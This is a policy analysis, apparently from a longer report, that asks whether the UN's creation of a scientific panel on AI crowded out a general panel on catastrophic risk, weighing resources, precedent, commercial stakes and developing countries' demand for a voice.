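AI has a large share of the attention. Guterres said in mid-September 2026 that AI would be "a major topic" in his talks with world leaders the following week, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). A few days later, several of the panel's members complained about predictions of extinction. One of these predictions came from an engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July and who, according to The Straits Times, thought it might already be "too late to avoid" the end of humanity.

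But diplomats evidently had time for more than one scientific panel in this period. Governments asked for a panel on antimicrobial resistance in the same month that they adopted the Global Digital Compact, and they founded the panels on nuclear war and chemicals before Spain and Costa Rica had concluded the talks on AI. Governments also kept the category of catastrophic risk, writing "catastrophic and existential risks" into the opening paragraphs of the Pact for the Future, where they agreed to the AI panel.

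Attention to AI may have helped the case for a general panel, because the claim that AI could cause human extinction makes it easier to talk about extinction in general. One could still argue that supporters of a general panel missed their best chance in 2024 because they were busy with AI. On that view, the shift was in what advocates worked on, rather than in what officials noticed.

### Resources

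The AI panel probably diverted few experts and little money from a possible general panel. The Assembly chose the AI panel's members for their expertise in AI and related fields, so a specialist in volcanic ash or grain reserves had little reason to apply. Bressler and Alstott's illustrative list for a general panel has eight task forces on specific risks, and only the one on AI would have competed directly for the same experts. Four donors fund the AI panel, and staff whom the UN already employed provide most of its support. A general panel would need donors too, but rich countries could still afford to fund one after three governments paid for the inexpensive AI panel.

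The loss of advocates is a more plausible explanation. People who worry about human extinction were the most likely supporters of a general panel, and some of their organisations have turned to AI. For example, 80,000 Hours, a British charity that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on advanced AI. But because it works on careers rather than UN institutions, the general panel lost possible recruits, not an active campaign.

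The timing gives this explanation a little support. Bressler and Alstott published their design six weeks before the Bletchley summit, when many of the people who might have taken it up were turning their attention to AI. But Bressler later knew of nobody working to implement the proposal, and it is hard to tell whether the idea lost its supporters or never had any. The yearly grant records of foundations that fund work on catastrophic risk would show whether money for other hazards fell after 2023 or whether funders just added money for AI. Only a fall would be evidence that AI took resources from the rest of the field. Interviews with researchers who moved to AI could establish whether any had planned to campaign for a general panel.

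### Precedent

The AI panel might also have led states to expect a separate panel for each technology or hazard. Diplomats would then respond to a proposal for a general panel by saying that AI already has its own and that other subjects should follow its example. The clearest evidence would be a government citing the AI panel as a reason to reject something broader. The UN's accounts of the two Assembly meetings that founded the AI panel and appointed its members mention no such remark, but this is weak evidence against the idea because nobody at those meetings had proposed anything broader.

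Governments were setting up a separate panel for each subject long before the AI panel. UNSCEAR dates from 1955, and governments committed to the chemicals panel months before ChatGPT came out. The AI panel followed this pattern and at most strengthened it. Guterres continued it in September 2026. Digital Trends reports that he backed the panel's findings on loss of control and called for another international body, again only for AI, to set standards.

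The AI panel modestly weakens the case for a general panel, because supporters can no longer say that no body has an intergovernmental mandate to assess AI. They can still point out that the AI panel's mandate excludes military AI and state biological weapons, and that no one has the main task of assessing the links between AI and other hazards.

### Absence before 2023

None of these versions can explain why there was no general panel before 2023, because the UN was not yet discussing an AI panel that could have competed with one.

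Someone who believes in displacement could accept this and still argue that AI could explain why the idea of a general panel made no progress between 2023 and 2025. Governments were unusually willing to found scientific panels in those years, and the idea had its best design to date, so it should have advanced then. But no draft, delegation or campaign for a general panel was visible in that period, and displacement requires that at least one of these was stopped or diverted. If governments had dropped the AI panel from the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they would most likely have ended up with neither panel.

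The AI panel could also make it easier to propose a general panel on catastrophic risk. It has shown that scientists appointed through the UN can write about catastrophic harm that has no historical record, and say openly which of their claims rest on evidence and which on extrapolation. Governments that doubt whether unprecedented risks can be assessed can now refer to its work.

The AI panel consists of independent experts, so its creation does not show that 193 governments could approve a summary on extinction, which is what Bressler and Alstott wanted. It also provoked the charge that the UN was exceeding its mandate, which the United States could make more forcefully against a panel that covered nuclear weapons. Advocates of a broader panel will have a working model to cite if the 2027 review leads governments to extend this one, but opponents will cite it if governments let it lapse.

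### What AI had that the general category lacked

The creation of an AI panel and the absence of a general one may both result from governments preferring to act on single hazards with visible economic stakes. If so, neither outcome need have affected the other. The preference for single subjects fits every panel that states have founded. The economic part fits less well, because states founded a panel on nuclear war without any industry asking for it, while quantum technologies have an industry but had no panel at the end of 2025.

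Leading AI companies' combined annual revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models released in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Finance and industry ministers in other countries therefore have an immediate reason to want independent advice about AI. The same commercial stakes explain some of the resistance, since the American delegate objected partly on grounds of economic competition. Hardly any company makes money from catastrophic risk in general, so commercial interests create neither demand for advice on the whole category nor resistance to it.

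The AI panel followed a recent shock, the arrival of ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. The break-in at Hugging Face cannot explain the panel, because governments had founded it a year earlier. Shocks alone do not explain much, though. COVID-19 was a far greater one, and it led governments to adopt a pandemic agreement and Guterres to propose an Emergency Platform, but it did not lead to a panel on catastrophes. A shock usually involves one hazard, and officials respond by asking for work on that hazard. To ask for a panel on catastrophic risk in general, they would have to see a pandemic as one example of a wider problem.

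The most important difference may be developing countries' demand for a voice in AI governance. The AI panel's members cite a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of the subject. In August 2025 Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called the "full inclusion of developing countries" key to shaping the future of AI governance. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, the Group of 77 (2026) stressed that it had always wanted a transparent, merit-based selection with regional diversity. Eight of the 40 members are from Africa, whereas the academic literature on catastrophic risk has hardly any African authors.

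This demand existed because richer countries were already making decisions about AI that affected everybody, at the Bletchley summit and through the OECD's initiative, and so were the companies. A UN panel offered excluded governments a way to take part. Nobody is making comparable decisions about catastrophic risk as a whole, so no government feels left out. A developing country might care a great deal about famine after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption, but it has more reason to ask for help with food reserves than for a seat on a panel.

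Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the AI panel, and Spain later gave money and offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting. But Guterres had already done the harder part by appointing an advisory body whose report gave governments a specific proposal to adopt. He did not appoint such a body for global shocks, and instead proposed a platform and a risk report. His successor could appoint a temporary group of experts on catastrophic risk, as Guterres did for AI, and ask it for one report, which could recommend a panel if the group thinks one is needed. This would not require a vote, but it would need funding.
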